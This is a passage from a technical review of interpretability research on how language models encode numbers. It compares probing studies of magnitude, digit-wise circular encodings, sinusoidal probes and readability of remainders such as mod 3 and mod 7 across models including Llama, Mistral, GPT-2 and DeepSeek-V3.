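The numeration tests, which check whether a model links "3" with "three", came in the same three versions. On the strict version, where "3" has to be closer to "three" than to "four", every model scored between 47% and 59%. Most GloVe versions did well when the alternative was a distant word such as "billion", but one passed only 10% of these tests, far below chance, possibly because digits so often come right before "billion".

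Naik and colleagues called the embeddings "inadequate" for precise work with numbers. They attributed the good scores on the broad test to context. Month names and percent signs appear after the numbers 1 to 10, while "census" and "election" are typical after numbers above 500. A model could use such context to distinguish small numbers from large ones without learning that 4 comes between 3 and 5.

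Wallace and colleagues found "a surprising degree of numeracy" in much the same kind of vectors. Their own explanation for the difference is that Naik and colleagues relied on nearest neighbours and cosine distance, while neural probes can pick up complicated nonlinear relationships. But nonlinearity isn't necessary to explain it, since linear regression also read size well from GloVe. Distance counts all entries of a vector, whereas a probe can ignore most of them. Suppose the embedding of n has two entries, n itself and a second one that is 10 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Then 3 is at distance 2 from 5 and about 10 from 4, so it fails the strict test, yet a linear probe reads the size perfectly from the first entry. (Naik and colleagues got similar results with ordinary distance in place of the cosine.)

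In one experiment, Naik and colleagues did predict size, estimating each number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours. They got R squared scores between 0.41 and 0.83 for the ready-made embeddings. This method had the same handicap, because the neighbours still depended on all entries of the embedding vectors.

The results on numeration don't conflict either. Wallace and colleagues also probed number words below 100 with good results, but a probe that only has to work on words can succeed even if the vectors for "three" and "3" are far apart. The two papers suggest that a number's size could be read from these vectors along the right direction, but that size was far from the main factor in which vectors were close together.

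### Logarithms in larger models

Zhu and colleagues extended this work to large language models and to numbers of up to 10 digits, using linear probes for log₂ of the numbers in addition questions.

After the first transformer layer of LLaMA-2-7B, numbers of the same length get almost the same prediction, so the probe mostly recovers the number of digits. At layer 10 the predictions follow the true values closely, but by layer 30 they are noisier again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate. LLaMA-2-13B did no better than the 7B model, while Mistral-7B did better than both.

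The probes worked both at the number's last digit and at later positions in the question. With 8-digit numbers, a probe at the "5" of 12345678 could read the partial number 12345. Length can't help the probe in this experiment, because all partial numbers at a given position have the same number of digits.

Zhu and colleagues also controlled for length in the main experiment. For each question they drew a random number with as many digits as the two operands, never showed it to the model, and trained probes to predict it. Such a probe can learn the number's length from the hidden state but nothing else about it. The probes for the real operands consistently did better, so the hidden states contain more information about size than the digit count.

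Successfully predicting a number's logarithm from hidden states doesn't establish that the model's own scale is logarithmic. The researchers chose the logarithm to keep the regression stable, and a vector with 4,096 entries can encode both log n and n. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, instead examined distances between hidden states, as Naik and colleagues had done. He placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five simple sentences and averaged the hidden states for each number. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between logarithms accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences between raw values accounted for only 14–32%. Digit count explained much less than log size did.

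This does not conflict with the work of Zhu and colleagues, although Cacioli says they found a linear scale and presents his result as settling the disagreement. "Linearly" in their title describes the probe, and the probe's target was log₂ n. Cacioli's own regression probe was useless for finding where size is represented best, because with only 26 numbers and 4,096 entries, it fitted log size with an R squared of 1.0 at every layer.

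### What a high R squared leaves open

Zhu and colleagues used numbers from 10 to 10 billion, a range of 30 doublings. Because this range is so wide, R squared could be high even though fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true value.

The earlier calculation was for a probe that recovers only the number of digits. The following figures extend it, on the same assumptions, to a probe that also recovers the first digit or two. They come from arithmetic, not from the paper.

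| What the probe recovers | R squared | Typical error | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.99 | factor of 1.8 | about 1% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9998 | 9% | about 10% |
| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.999998 | 0.9% | about 80% |

By the 1% criterion, Zhu and colleagues' probes are less accurate than an estimate from just the number of digits and the first two digits would be. On a plot of R squared from 0 to 1, all three rows would appear to be at 1.

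Even a prediction within 1% doesn't identify a large number exactly. For 5,000,000,000, it leaves about 100 million candidates. Rounding the prediction recovers n exactly only if the probe's error in log₂ n stays below roughly 0.72/n. That limit is 0.009 for 84, which seems within reach, but about 0.00000000014 for 5 billion. The same difficulty shows up in the experiment with partial numbers, where the share of predictions within 1% fell as the number grew longer, while R squared stayed about the same.

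### Ordinary and scientific notation

Naik and colleagues had asked whether "3" and "three" have similar vectors. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied a related question in newer models, with numbers written in ordinary notation (580) or scientific notation (5.8 × 10²). They used seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions of the form "Which is larger, a or b?", with one number in each notation. The numbers had 2 to 9 digits, and there were 8,000 questions for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used ridge regression to predict log₂ of each number from the hidden state at its last token. They chose the layer using the validation data.

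For Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations reached an R squared above 0.998, with a median relative error of about 2.3%. The median error is more informative, because an R squared of 0.998 on these numbers is compatible with a typical error of 27%. Knowing only a number's length and first digit would give a median error of about 4.5%.

Probes trained on only one notation did badly on the other. The probe for ordinary numerals got an R squared of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe for scientific notation got 0.34 on ordinary numerals. For numbers of 2 to 9 digits, and under the usual definition of R squared, these values correspond to typical errors by factors of about 34 and 75.

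The joint probe could succeed even if the model does not convert both notations to a common scale. Suppose one entry of the hidden state contains log₂ n for ordinary numerals and 0 for scientific ones, and a second entry does the reverse. The sum of the two entries gives the right size in both notations, so a joint probe would be perfect. But the second entry is always 0 for ordinary numerals, so a probe trained only on them would learn to give it no weight and would output the same value for every number in scientific notation.

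The failed transfer doesn't rule out a common scale either. A probe trained on one notation may rely partly on cues that exist only in that notation, such as the number of digit tokens in 580 or the exponent at the end of 5.8 × 10², and miss a common direction. Yuchi and colleagues make a similar point when they call the single-notation probes underdetermined. One could test this by applying the joint probe to a third notation, such as number words, without retraining it.

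Real text proved much harder than the artificial questions. Yuchi and colleagues extracted 5,000 numerals from scientific papers on arXiv and trained new probes on 4,000 of them. On held-out numerals, the best probe for Mistral-7B had a median relative error of 19.06% and an R squared of 0.51. Both figures can only hold if some predictions are very wrong. If the errors were normally distributed, the figures would imply that numbers in scientific papers typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 1.4, and they surely vary more than that. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the sizes of numbers with different roles in a text may be encoded in different parts of the hidden state, so a single linear probe can't read them all. They also say that the 2.3% error on artificial questions was possible only because the probe had overfitted to a very specific prompt format.

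### Telling 570 from 580

The numbers 570 and 580 differ by 1.75%, which is less than the probe's median error of 2.3%. Half of the predictions for 570 should fall between 557 and 583, and half of those for 580 between 567 and 593, so the two ranges largely overlap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probe would put the two numbers in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It would reach 95% for a pair like 570 and 617. With the median error of 19.06% from the scientific papers, it would order 570 and 580 correctly 52% of the time.

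The measured results are worse than this calculation suggests. When Yuchi and colleagues ordered pairs by the sizes that the regression probes predicted, accuracy began to decline once the numbers were within a factor of two, and it was at chance when they were less than about 15% apart. The 2.3% is for Mistral-7B, but the decline occurred in all the models. A likely reason is that a median doesn't reflect how large the worse half of the errors are. Each pair also contains one numeral in each notation, so a probe that tends to slightly overestimate numbers in one notation will get close pairs wrong even if its errors are small.

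Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe directly to predict which number is larger from the hidden state at the end of the question. It did better on close pairs than comparing the two size estimates, so the hidden states contain finer information about order than those estimates do. Similarly, the list-maximum probes of 2019 did better than their decoding errors would suggest.

There is strong evidence that approximate size is linearly decodable. The result holds across several model families and many orders of magnitude, and after controlling for length. These probes can't recover the exact value, except perhaps for small numbers, but that doesn't mean the models lack it. Mistral-7B answers most 4-digit addition questions correctly, which it could hardly do from an estimate off by a percent or two. The hidden states at the separate token positions still contain the digits, and Štefánik and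 colleagues recovered input numbers more accurately than earlier probes did by building sine waves into the probe.

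## Digit-wise, circular and nonlinear probes

When a regression that predicts a number's size fails to recover the exact value, either the vectors don't contain that value or they encode it in a form the regression can't capture. Several groups have since designed probes for circular or wave-shaped encodings, and these probes recover exact numbers.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models encode a number digit by digit and not as a single value. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each number up to 2,000, with no other text, and took the hidden state h at the number's last token. Their circular probe reads one digit in three steps:

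1. Multiply h by a matrix with two rows, which gives a point in a plane.
2. Take the angle of that point as seen from the origin.
3. Divide the angle by 36 degrees and round to the nearest digit, with 10 counting as 0.

The training target for each digit is its point on the T = 10 circle described earlier, and the matrix is fitted by least squares. For 84, a perfect probe for the tens digit gives an angle of 288 degrees, which corresponds to 8, and a perfect probe for the units digit gives 144 degrees, which corresponds to 4. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was correct.

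The probes got 91% of numbers right in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layer 3 and all later layers, and 96% and 100% in the best layer. The accuracy for each digit must be at least as high. If errors in the four digits are independent, 91% accuracy on full numbers means about 98% per digit. The earliest layers did worse because attention had not yet brought the earlier digits to the last token.

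Levy and Geva repeated the procedure with numbers written in other bases. The table shows some of the results, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Base | Digits needed | Angle between neighbouring digits | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 180° | 16% (24%) | 13% (28%) |
| 5 | 5 | 72° | 67% (84%) | 72% (98%) |
| 7 | 4 | 51° | 8% (10%) | 5% (8%) |
| 10 | 4 | 36° | 91% (96%) | 92% (100%) |
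| 13 | 3 | 28° | 6% (10%) | 6% (18%) |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.18° | 0% (2%) | 0% (3%) |

In base 2000 the whole value is practically a single digit, so Levy and Geva treat the last row as the test of a direct encoding of value. The test is very hard because neighbouring values are 200 times closer together on the circle than digits are in base 10. A probe with a typical error of one degree would be off by about six, but would still miss the exact number more than nine times in ten. The low score therefore rules out a precise circular encoding of the whole value, but not an approximate one.

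Bases 7 and 13 make a fairer comparison, because they need no more digits than base 10 and the angles are similar. The probes did badly on both, so there is something special about base 10 in these vectors. (Base 2 looks worse than it is. Getting all 11 digits right 16% of the time corresponds to about 85% per digit if the errors are independent.)

The good result for base 5 is hard to explain if the hidden states contain only separate decimal digits. In base 5, 84 is 314 and 87 is 322, so the middle digit depends on both the tens digit and whether the last decimal digit is at least 5. If the hidden state were just a sum of one vector per decimal digit, the least-squares fit would put 84 and 87 at the same angle for this middle digit, halfway between 1 and 2, and the probe would get about half of such digits wrong. It could not get every digit right for 67% of numbers, let alone 98%. This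 calculation isn't in the paper, but it implies that the hidden states also combine information across decimal digits.

Levy and Geva also applied the Llama probes, which they had trained only on numerals, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". The probes got 68.6% right in the best layer. This is some evidence that numerals and number words share a representation, although picking the best layer somewhat inflates the score.

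### Exact values from waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to recover exact values from number embeddings. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which all use one token for each integer from 0 to 999.

An ordinary classifier with 1,000 outputs doesn't work here. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so if the researchers hold it out for testing, the classifier never learns any weights for the output "42". The sinusoidal probe gets around this by computing the weights for every output from a formula:

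score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in x)

Here x is the embedding and s(i) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of the integer i at various frequencies. The learned matrices W_in and W_out map both to vectors with 100 entries, and the probe outputs the integer with the highest score. Since s(42) is known in advance, the probe can recognise 42 after training only on other numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probe with 20-fold cross-validation. For each held-out embedding, the probe chose among all 1,000 integers, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. They report near-perfect accuracy for almost all of the models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. Linear regression, regression on the logarithm and a version of the probe that used binary digits instead of waves were all less accurate.

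OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sinusoidal probe did badly on it, and its embeddings show little regular wave structure, yet the model makes almost no addition errors. A sinusoidal probe, like a regression on size, can evidently miss a representation with a different shape.

Earlier probes missed the precision because they had to read the whole value from one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and reached an R squared of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added numbers by adding positions along this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Waves avoid this problem because a slow wave only has to place the number roughly and faster waves determine the rest, as in Zhou and colleagues' addition model.

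Štefánik and colleagues tightened the probe by giving each feature exactly one sine wave:

score(i) = Σₖ Aₖ sin(ωₖi + φₖ) · (W_in x)ₖ

with the amplitude Aₖ, frequency ωₖ and phase φₖ learned in training. They applied it to the hidden states of six models at every layer, with numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine, cooking and dates. Both versions of the probe exceeded 90% accuracy on held-out numbers in most cases. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers.

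This suggests that Yuchi and colleagues' poor results on scientific papers reflect a limitation of their linear probe. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, since Štefánik and colleagues used other models and only integers up to 999. Training data also matters, since their probes did poorly on natural sentences when trained on artificial arithmetic prompts but worked on both when trained on natural sentences.

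A probe they trained on all layers but one was also close to 100% accurate on the held-out layer, as long as that was a middle layer. They attribute this mainly to the residual stream, which carries the number forward. High accuracy in the middle layers therefore shows that the number is still present, but doesn't show that the model has computed anything with it.

### When a linear probe fails

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared four kinds of probe in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, and their results appear to show that decoding digits requires a nonlinear probe. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the hundreds digit that the model was about to output. They fitted each kind of probe separately at each of the 26 layers, using 800 questions, 70% of them for training.

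| Probe | How it produces a digit | Weights applied to each entry of h | Accuracy in the last 4–5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | rounds a single weighted sum | 1 | low, as at all layers |
| Circular | converts an angle in a plane | 2 | about 92% |
| Logistic regression | takes the largest of ten weighted sums | 10 | about 92% |
| Network with one hidden layer | takes the largest of ten scores computed from 512 units | 512 | about 92% |

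The accuracy of the three successful probes rose gradually with depth, then levelled off. This fits the plots of the hidden states, in which the digits form no clear groups at layer 15 but lie in separate clusters around a circle at layer 25. Phi-3, which uses a different tokenizer, gave similar results.

Sun and colleagues call only the first probe linear, but logistic regression also uses only weighted sums, and it did as well as the network. So the digit could be read linearly, and the first probe failed because it treated the digit as a quantity.

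Digits arranged on a circle show how much a linear regression and a linear classifier can differ. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around the circle, the best single weighted sum predicts 3.5, 1.9, 1.3, 1.9 and 3.5 for 0 to 4, and its predictions for 5 to 9 mirror these on the other side of 4.5. After rounding, at most two digits are right (4 and 5, depending on how halves are rounded), whereas a classifier with one weighted sum per digit gets all ten right. Sun and colleagues' data contain only the digits 2 to 9, and the same regression on a perfect circle would get half of those right, so the circle may not fully explain why their regression did so badly.

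The failed regression is evidence that the hidden state does not encode the size of the sum linearly with an error well below 100. The hundreds digit is the sum divided by 100, rounded down, so the regression should have predicted it well from such an encoding, unless 560 training examples were too few to find it.

The circular probe is also linear until its last step. As the section on mathematics showed, ten weighted sums can pick out the nearest of ten points on a circle, so a ten-way linear classifier can read any digit that a circular probe can. The sinusoidal probe is likewise linear until its last step, because its score for each integer i is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts Zhu and colleagues' finding of a linear encoding. It does contradict the idea that a single line encodes the exact value, but their own probe is a linear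 classifier with constrained weights.

A more flexible probe can do better than a circular one on messier data. Sun and colleagues trained probes on plain additions, then applied them to solutions the model wrote in free-form text. At each probe's best layer, logistic regression recovered 87% of the model's output digits, the neural network probe 85%, the circular probe 66% and linear regression 3%. One likely reason for the circular probe's lower score than the top two is that the hidden states contain useful information outside the plane it uses.

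### Does the probe do the arithmetic itself?

Critics of complex probes fear that a probe may compute a property itself rather than read it from the model's representations. How likely this is depends on the property as well as on the probe.

A linear probe cannot compute the last digit of a sum from the circular representations of the operands' last digits. This would require products, as the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b shows, and a linear probe computes only weighted sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* illustrates this with a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the answer position, linear probes could read the last digits of both operands but could barely read the last digit of the sum. After the model received additional training with numeric targets, linear probes could read the sum's last digit too. Both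 tests used the same kind of probe, so the difference must come from the model.

Decoding the hundreds digit of a sum is weaker evidence that the model computed the sum, because a logistic probe could do most of the addition itself if the hidden state held both operands precisely enough. The probe can compute a + b as a weighted sum, and a linear classifier can divide the possible values into intervals that correspond to hundreds digits.

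Sun and colleagues tested whether their probes did something like this. At layer 5, network probes could already read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding the operands themselves, they should also have found the hundreds digit of the sum at that layer, but they could do this well only in deep layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the answer that is already in the hidden state. Their test covers only these probes, and a larger network with more than 560 training examples might well learn to add. But on plain additions, the network probes were no more accurate than logistic regression despite their extra capacity, so it is unlikely that they were doing much arithmetic of their own.

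As a different control, Kadlčík and colleagues ran their probes on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, and accuracy dropped to zero. This shows that the test procedure doesn't leak the answers. It can't show that the probes are too simple to do any computation of their own, because even a powerful probe can't predict randomly assigned labels for numbers it has never seen. Levy and Geva's results for bases 7 and 13 are more informative on this point, because n determines its digits in these bases just as it determines its decimal digits, yet the circular probe failed to find them.

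### Size and digits in one vector

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to hidden states explains how a size probe and a digit probe can both work on the same vector. They reduced the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 to their 100 main directions of variation, then used linear regression to fit the helix's line and four circles to the reduced states. The table gives the coordinates of three numbers on an ideal helix.

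| Number | Position along the line | Angle, T = 100 | Angle, T = 10 | Angle, T = 5 | Angle, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 84 | 302° | 144° | 288° | 0° |
| 85 | 85 | 306° | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 74 | 74 | 266° | 144° | 288° | 0° |

From 84 to 85, the line and the slowest circle barely move, while all the faster circles turn a good deal. From 84 to 74, the faster circles barely change, while the line and the slowest circle move more. A probe can therefore read size from the line alone or the last digit from the circles alone. In GPT-J, the fitted directions were mostly at right angles, which makes this separation easy. However, the line overlapped with the sine of period 100, so for numbers from 0 to 99 it is hard to tell whether a size probe reads a straight line or part of a slow wave.

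The helix also gives an alternative explanation for the mistakes that led Levy and Geva to their hypothesis. They asked Llama-3-8B for 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most wrong answers were off by multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. They argue that if the model added noisy values, its errors should cluster around the correct sum, so when the sum is 833, 831 would be a more likely mistake than 823.

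In a second task, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared noisy values should have been much more accurate on the hundreds than on the units.

These results count against a single noisy number line, but they don't favour separate digits over a helix. On the helix, 74 and 84 have the same position on every circle except the slowest, so a small error on that circle can turn one into the other. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake too, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 74% of its wrong numeric answers were off by exactly 10. A forgotten carry would have the same effect however the model represents numbers, but they found no sign of forgotten carries in the answers that were 10 too low.

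The two accounts differ on what happens between 79 and 80. If the tens digit has its own circle, the angle jumps by 36 degrees there and stays the same from 80 to 89. On a smooth wave with period 100, the angle changes by 3.6 degrees at every step. To test for a smooth curve, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the numbers that do onto it. The held-out numbers landed roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is only modest evidence for the smooth wave, because the fit assumed one. A sharper test would check whether Levy and Geva's probe for the tens digit makes most of its errors on numbers ending in 0 or 9, since on a smooth wave these lie less than 2 degrees from the border with the neighbouring tens digit.

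Cacioli found that digit count explained only 8–15% of the variation in distance between hidden states, and concluded that digits matter less than size. But digit count does not identify which digits a number contains, since 84 and 27 both have two. His figures show that size dominates the distances, but the hidden states could still encode digits precisely in directions that contribute little to those distances.

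The evidence that models store the parts of a number separately is better for longer numbers. GPT-J's representations jump at 100, where three-digit numbers begin, so the helix doesn't simply continue. Llama-3 splits 2164305 into the tokens 216, 430 and 5. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read the earlier tokens of such numbers from the hidden state at the last token, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Their sinusoidal probe recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for a token five places back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that uses a learned linear map to turn hidden states into token predictions, could recover number tokens at most two places back, and only about half the time. Researchers using only TunedLens would greatly underestimate how much of a long number the model keeps.

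## Reading parity and remainders from pretrained models

Even when a probe can recover a number's exact value, a linear probe may be unable to read the number's remainders. Fu and colleagues, who also trained their own models, tested this on eight pretrained ones. For each model, they took the embeddings of all integers from 0 to 999 that have their own token and fitted a logistic regression to predict n mod T for each T from 2 to 10.

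These probes work on the embeddings, so a good score on held-out numbers reflects how training arranged the embeddings. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for five of the eight models.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Mamba-2.8B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124M | 1.3B | 2.8B | 8B | 671B |
| Numbers tested | 819 | 1,000 | 877 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| mod 2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
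| mod 3 | −3.5 | 34.3 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| mod 4 | 64.5 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 82.0 | 98.4 |
| mod 5 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| mod 6 | 9.6 | 35.2 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| mod 7 | −9.4 | −7.1 | 5.7 | −10.2 | 84.4 |
| mod 8 | 36.9 | 29.9 | 49.5 | 54.5 | 95.4 |
| mod 9 | −6.9 | −2.9 | 30.6 | 10.5 | 92.0 |
| mod 10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Mamba-2.8B uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, so it is not a transformer. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the largest and newest of the eight, so the survey includes no model from 2025 or 2026. The other three are GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon-Mamba-7B.

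Probes predict parity and remainders mod 5 and mod 10 nearly perfectly in all eight models, with every kappa at least 98.4%. Even GPT-2's parity kappa of 99.4% corresponds to only two or three errors among 819 numbers.

Results for mod 3 vary much more. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL score below zero, Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llama-3.2-3B score 34.3%, 48.5% and 73.7% respectively, and the other three score above 98%. Fu and colleagues write that moduli with no factor in common with 10 stay mostly at chance. This holds for 7, but six of the eight models are well above chance for 3.

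The probe can clearly read the remainder mod 7 only from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings. Its kappas of 84.4% for mod 7 and 92.0% for mod 9 correspond to accuracies of 87% and 93%, compared with 14% and 11% for guessing. No weighting of one-hot digits gives either remainder for every number, and the probe had not seen the test numbers, so these embeddings must contain some structure beyond a list of digits.

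### Scores below chance

Most of the mod 7 scores are closer to −10% than to 0. Llama-3-8B's −10.2% means the probe got 5.5% of the remainders right, when guessing would get 14.3%. With 1,000 numbers, chance alone would rarely produce an accuracy below 11%.

As shown in the section on mathematics, cross-validation can push kappa below zero when the class means are equal. Simple arithmetic, which isn't in the paper, suggests a more specific reason here. Suppose the probe in effect guesses a number's remainder from numbers with similar embeddings, and these usually share most of its digits. Such numbers rarely have the same remainder mod 7. For example, changing one digit of 084 gives 27 other numbers, including 85, 74 and 184, but only 14 and 784 have the same remainder as 84. Averaged over all numbers up to 999, 6.7% of the numbers produced this way have the same remainder as the original,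 less than half the share expected for random numbers.

A probe that gave each number the remainder of a random number differing from it in one digit would have a kappa of −10% for mod 3, −9% for mod 7 and −10% for mod 9. GPT-2 XL's scores are −10.4%, −12.8% and −8.7%. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that GPT-2 XL's embeddings are far from random. They probably place numbers with similar digits close together, which helps a probe read the last digit but hurts it on remainders mod 3, 7 and 9.

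### Scores that smaller moduli explain

A probe can reach some of the middling scores with less information than they seem to require. By the earlier formula (S − 1)/(T − 1), a probe that can read only parity gets a kappa of 33% on mod 4 and 20% on mod 6. One that reads only the exact remainder mod 4 gets 43% on mod 8, and one that reads only the remainder mod 3 gets 25% on mod 9.

All eight models score well above 33% on mod 4, so their embeddings contain more than parity. GPT-2 has the lowest score. If its mod 4 probe gets parity right almost every time, it chooses correctly between the two remaining remainders about 74% of the time, which requires some information about the tens digit.

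On mod 6, GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL score below the 20% that parity alone would give. The other six models exceed it only because they also encode some information about the remainder mod 3. The remainders mod 2 and mod 3 together determine the remainder mod 6, so a high mod 6 score adds no information beyond high scores on those two.

Four models exceed 43% on mod 8, namely Mamba-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3. But this floor assumes a perfect remainder mod 4, and some of the models are well short of that. If a probe has kappa κ on mod S and guesses the rest, it gets

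κ · (S − 1)/(T − 1)

on mod T. The next table uses this formula to calculate what each model's mod 4 and mod 3 scores imply for mod 8 and mod 9. The mod 6 column combines parity and mod 3, assuming that their errors are independent. Each cell gives the implied kappa and then the actual one, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | mod 6, from 2 and 3 | mod 8, from 4 | mod 9, from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
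| GPT-2 | 17, actual 10 | 28, actual 37 | −1, actual −7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47, actual 35 | 41, actual 30 | 9, actual −3 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99, actual 99 | 41, actual 50 | 25, actual 31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100, actual 97 | 35, actual 55 | 25, actual 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99, actual 98 | 42, actual 95 | 25, actual 92 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores far above the implied score on both mod 8 and mod 9. On mod 8, Llama-3-8B scores 20 points above it, and Llama-3.2-3B, which isn't in the table, scores 11 points above. GPT-2 and Mamba-2.8B exceed it by smaller amounts, which are harder to judge because the survey gives no error bars.

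Several scores are below the implied value, which seems puzzling at first. In Llama-3-8B, the mod 3 probe is right for about 99.9% of numbers. Guessing among the three remainders mod 9 that match its output would be right about a third of the time, yet the mod 9 probe was right only 20% of the time. It did not use information that another linear probe had found in the same vectors.

The likely cause is overfitting. With 4,096 entries in each embedding and only 900 training numbers, the probe can rely on accidental differences between embeddings that don't carry over to new numbers. A low kappa in this survey therefore shows that one kind of probe failed with at most 900 examples, and the embeddings may contain information that the probe missed.

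### Model size or training data

Fu and colleagues note that remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 become readable in larger or newer models. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of newness.

Model size alone doesn't determine accuracy. Mamba-2.8B is nearly perfect on mod 3, while Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a similar architecture and two and a half times as many parameters, scores only 48.5%. Llama-3-8B does worse on mod 4 than Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL are perhaps the fairest comparison, because OpenAI trained both on the same collection of web pages. GPT-2 XL is twelve times as large and scores 13 points higher on mod 4, but it is no better on mod 3. The two Llama-3.2 models, which Meta released together, suggest that size does help. The 1-billion-parameter version scores 34.3% on mod 3, and the 3-billion-parameter version scores 73.7%.

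DeepSeek-V3 differs from the others in nearly everything, including its training text and tokenizer. Its embeddings have 7,168 entries, compared with 768 in GPT-2, so a linear probe can use many more directions. Training text with many factorisations and multiplication tables could plausibly teach a model to group the multiples of 7, but a survey of finished models can't test that. A test would have to vary the training data and keep the model the same, as the training runs in the next section do.

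The numbers tested also differ. GPT-2's probes had fewer training examples, and these were generally more common numbers because its tokenizer favours frequent ones.

### Numbers up to 999,999

For longer numbers, Fu and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. They tested all eight models except DeepSeek-V3 on six moduli.

| Modulus | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
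| 2 | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| 1000 | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| 7 | −1.8% | 2.7% |

Larger models have no advantage here. On mod 1000, both GPT-2 models score above 98%, while the three Llama models get between 88.4% and 92.1%. Much of the success may come from the digits in the last token, as a later section explains.

Probes for the remainder mod 7 perform at chance in all seven models. This remainder depends on several tokens. Since 1,001 is a multiple of 7, a six-digit number has the same remainder as its last three digits minus its first three. Llama-3 splits 216430 into 216 and 430, and 430 − 216 = 214, so both 214 and 216430 leave remainder 4. A model could find the remainder with one subtraction if its embeddings held the remainders of 216 and 430. Remainders mod 7 aren't readable from the embeddings of the three Llama models,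 so it's unsurprising that they aren't readable from the hidden states for longer numbers either.

The test on longer numbers did not include 3 or 9, although mod 3 would have been more informative. Because 1,000 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the remainder of a two-token number is the sum of its tokens' remainders, mod 3. Llama-3-8B's embeddings encode both of those remainders almost perfectly, but a linear probe can't add them itself, by the argument with nine pairs in the section on mathematics. If a linear probe could read the sum at the last token, the model must have combined the tokens.

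### What follows for divisibility questions

When someone asks a model whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, a linear probe can read the remainder from all the models tested, for both short and long numbers. For 3, whether a probe can read the remainder of a short number depends on the model.

The remainder after division by 7 is readable only from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, and the evidence covers only numbers below 1,000. If the probe's errors are spread evenly over the wrong remainders, it would miss 19 of the 143 multiples of 7 and wrongly classify about 19 other numbers as multiples. Its accuracy at deciding whether a number is divisible by 7 would then be 96.2%, compared with 85.7% for always answering "no".

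A model may answer questions about divisibility by 7 correctly even if a probe can't read remainders mod 7 from its embeddings. In the Llama 3 models that Kadlčík and colleagues tested, the sinusoidal probe recovered almost every number exactly from its embedding, and the number determines the remainder. A probe with seven outputs can't group the numbers correctly, but a model with many layers could identify a number such as 84 and then recall that it is a multiple of 7, or it could write out the division step by step.

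Even when a probe can read a remainder from a model, that doesn't show how the model answers. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends control tasks and causal tests alongside probes.

### Other probes of parity, divisibility and primality

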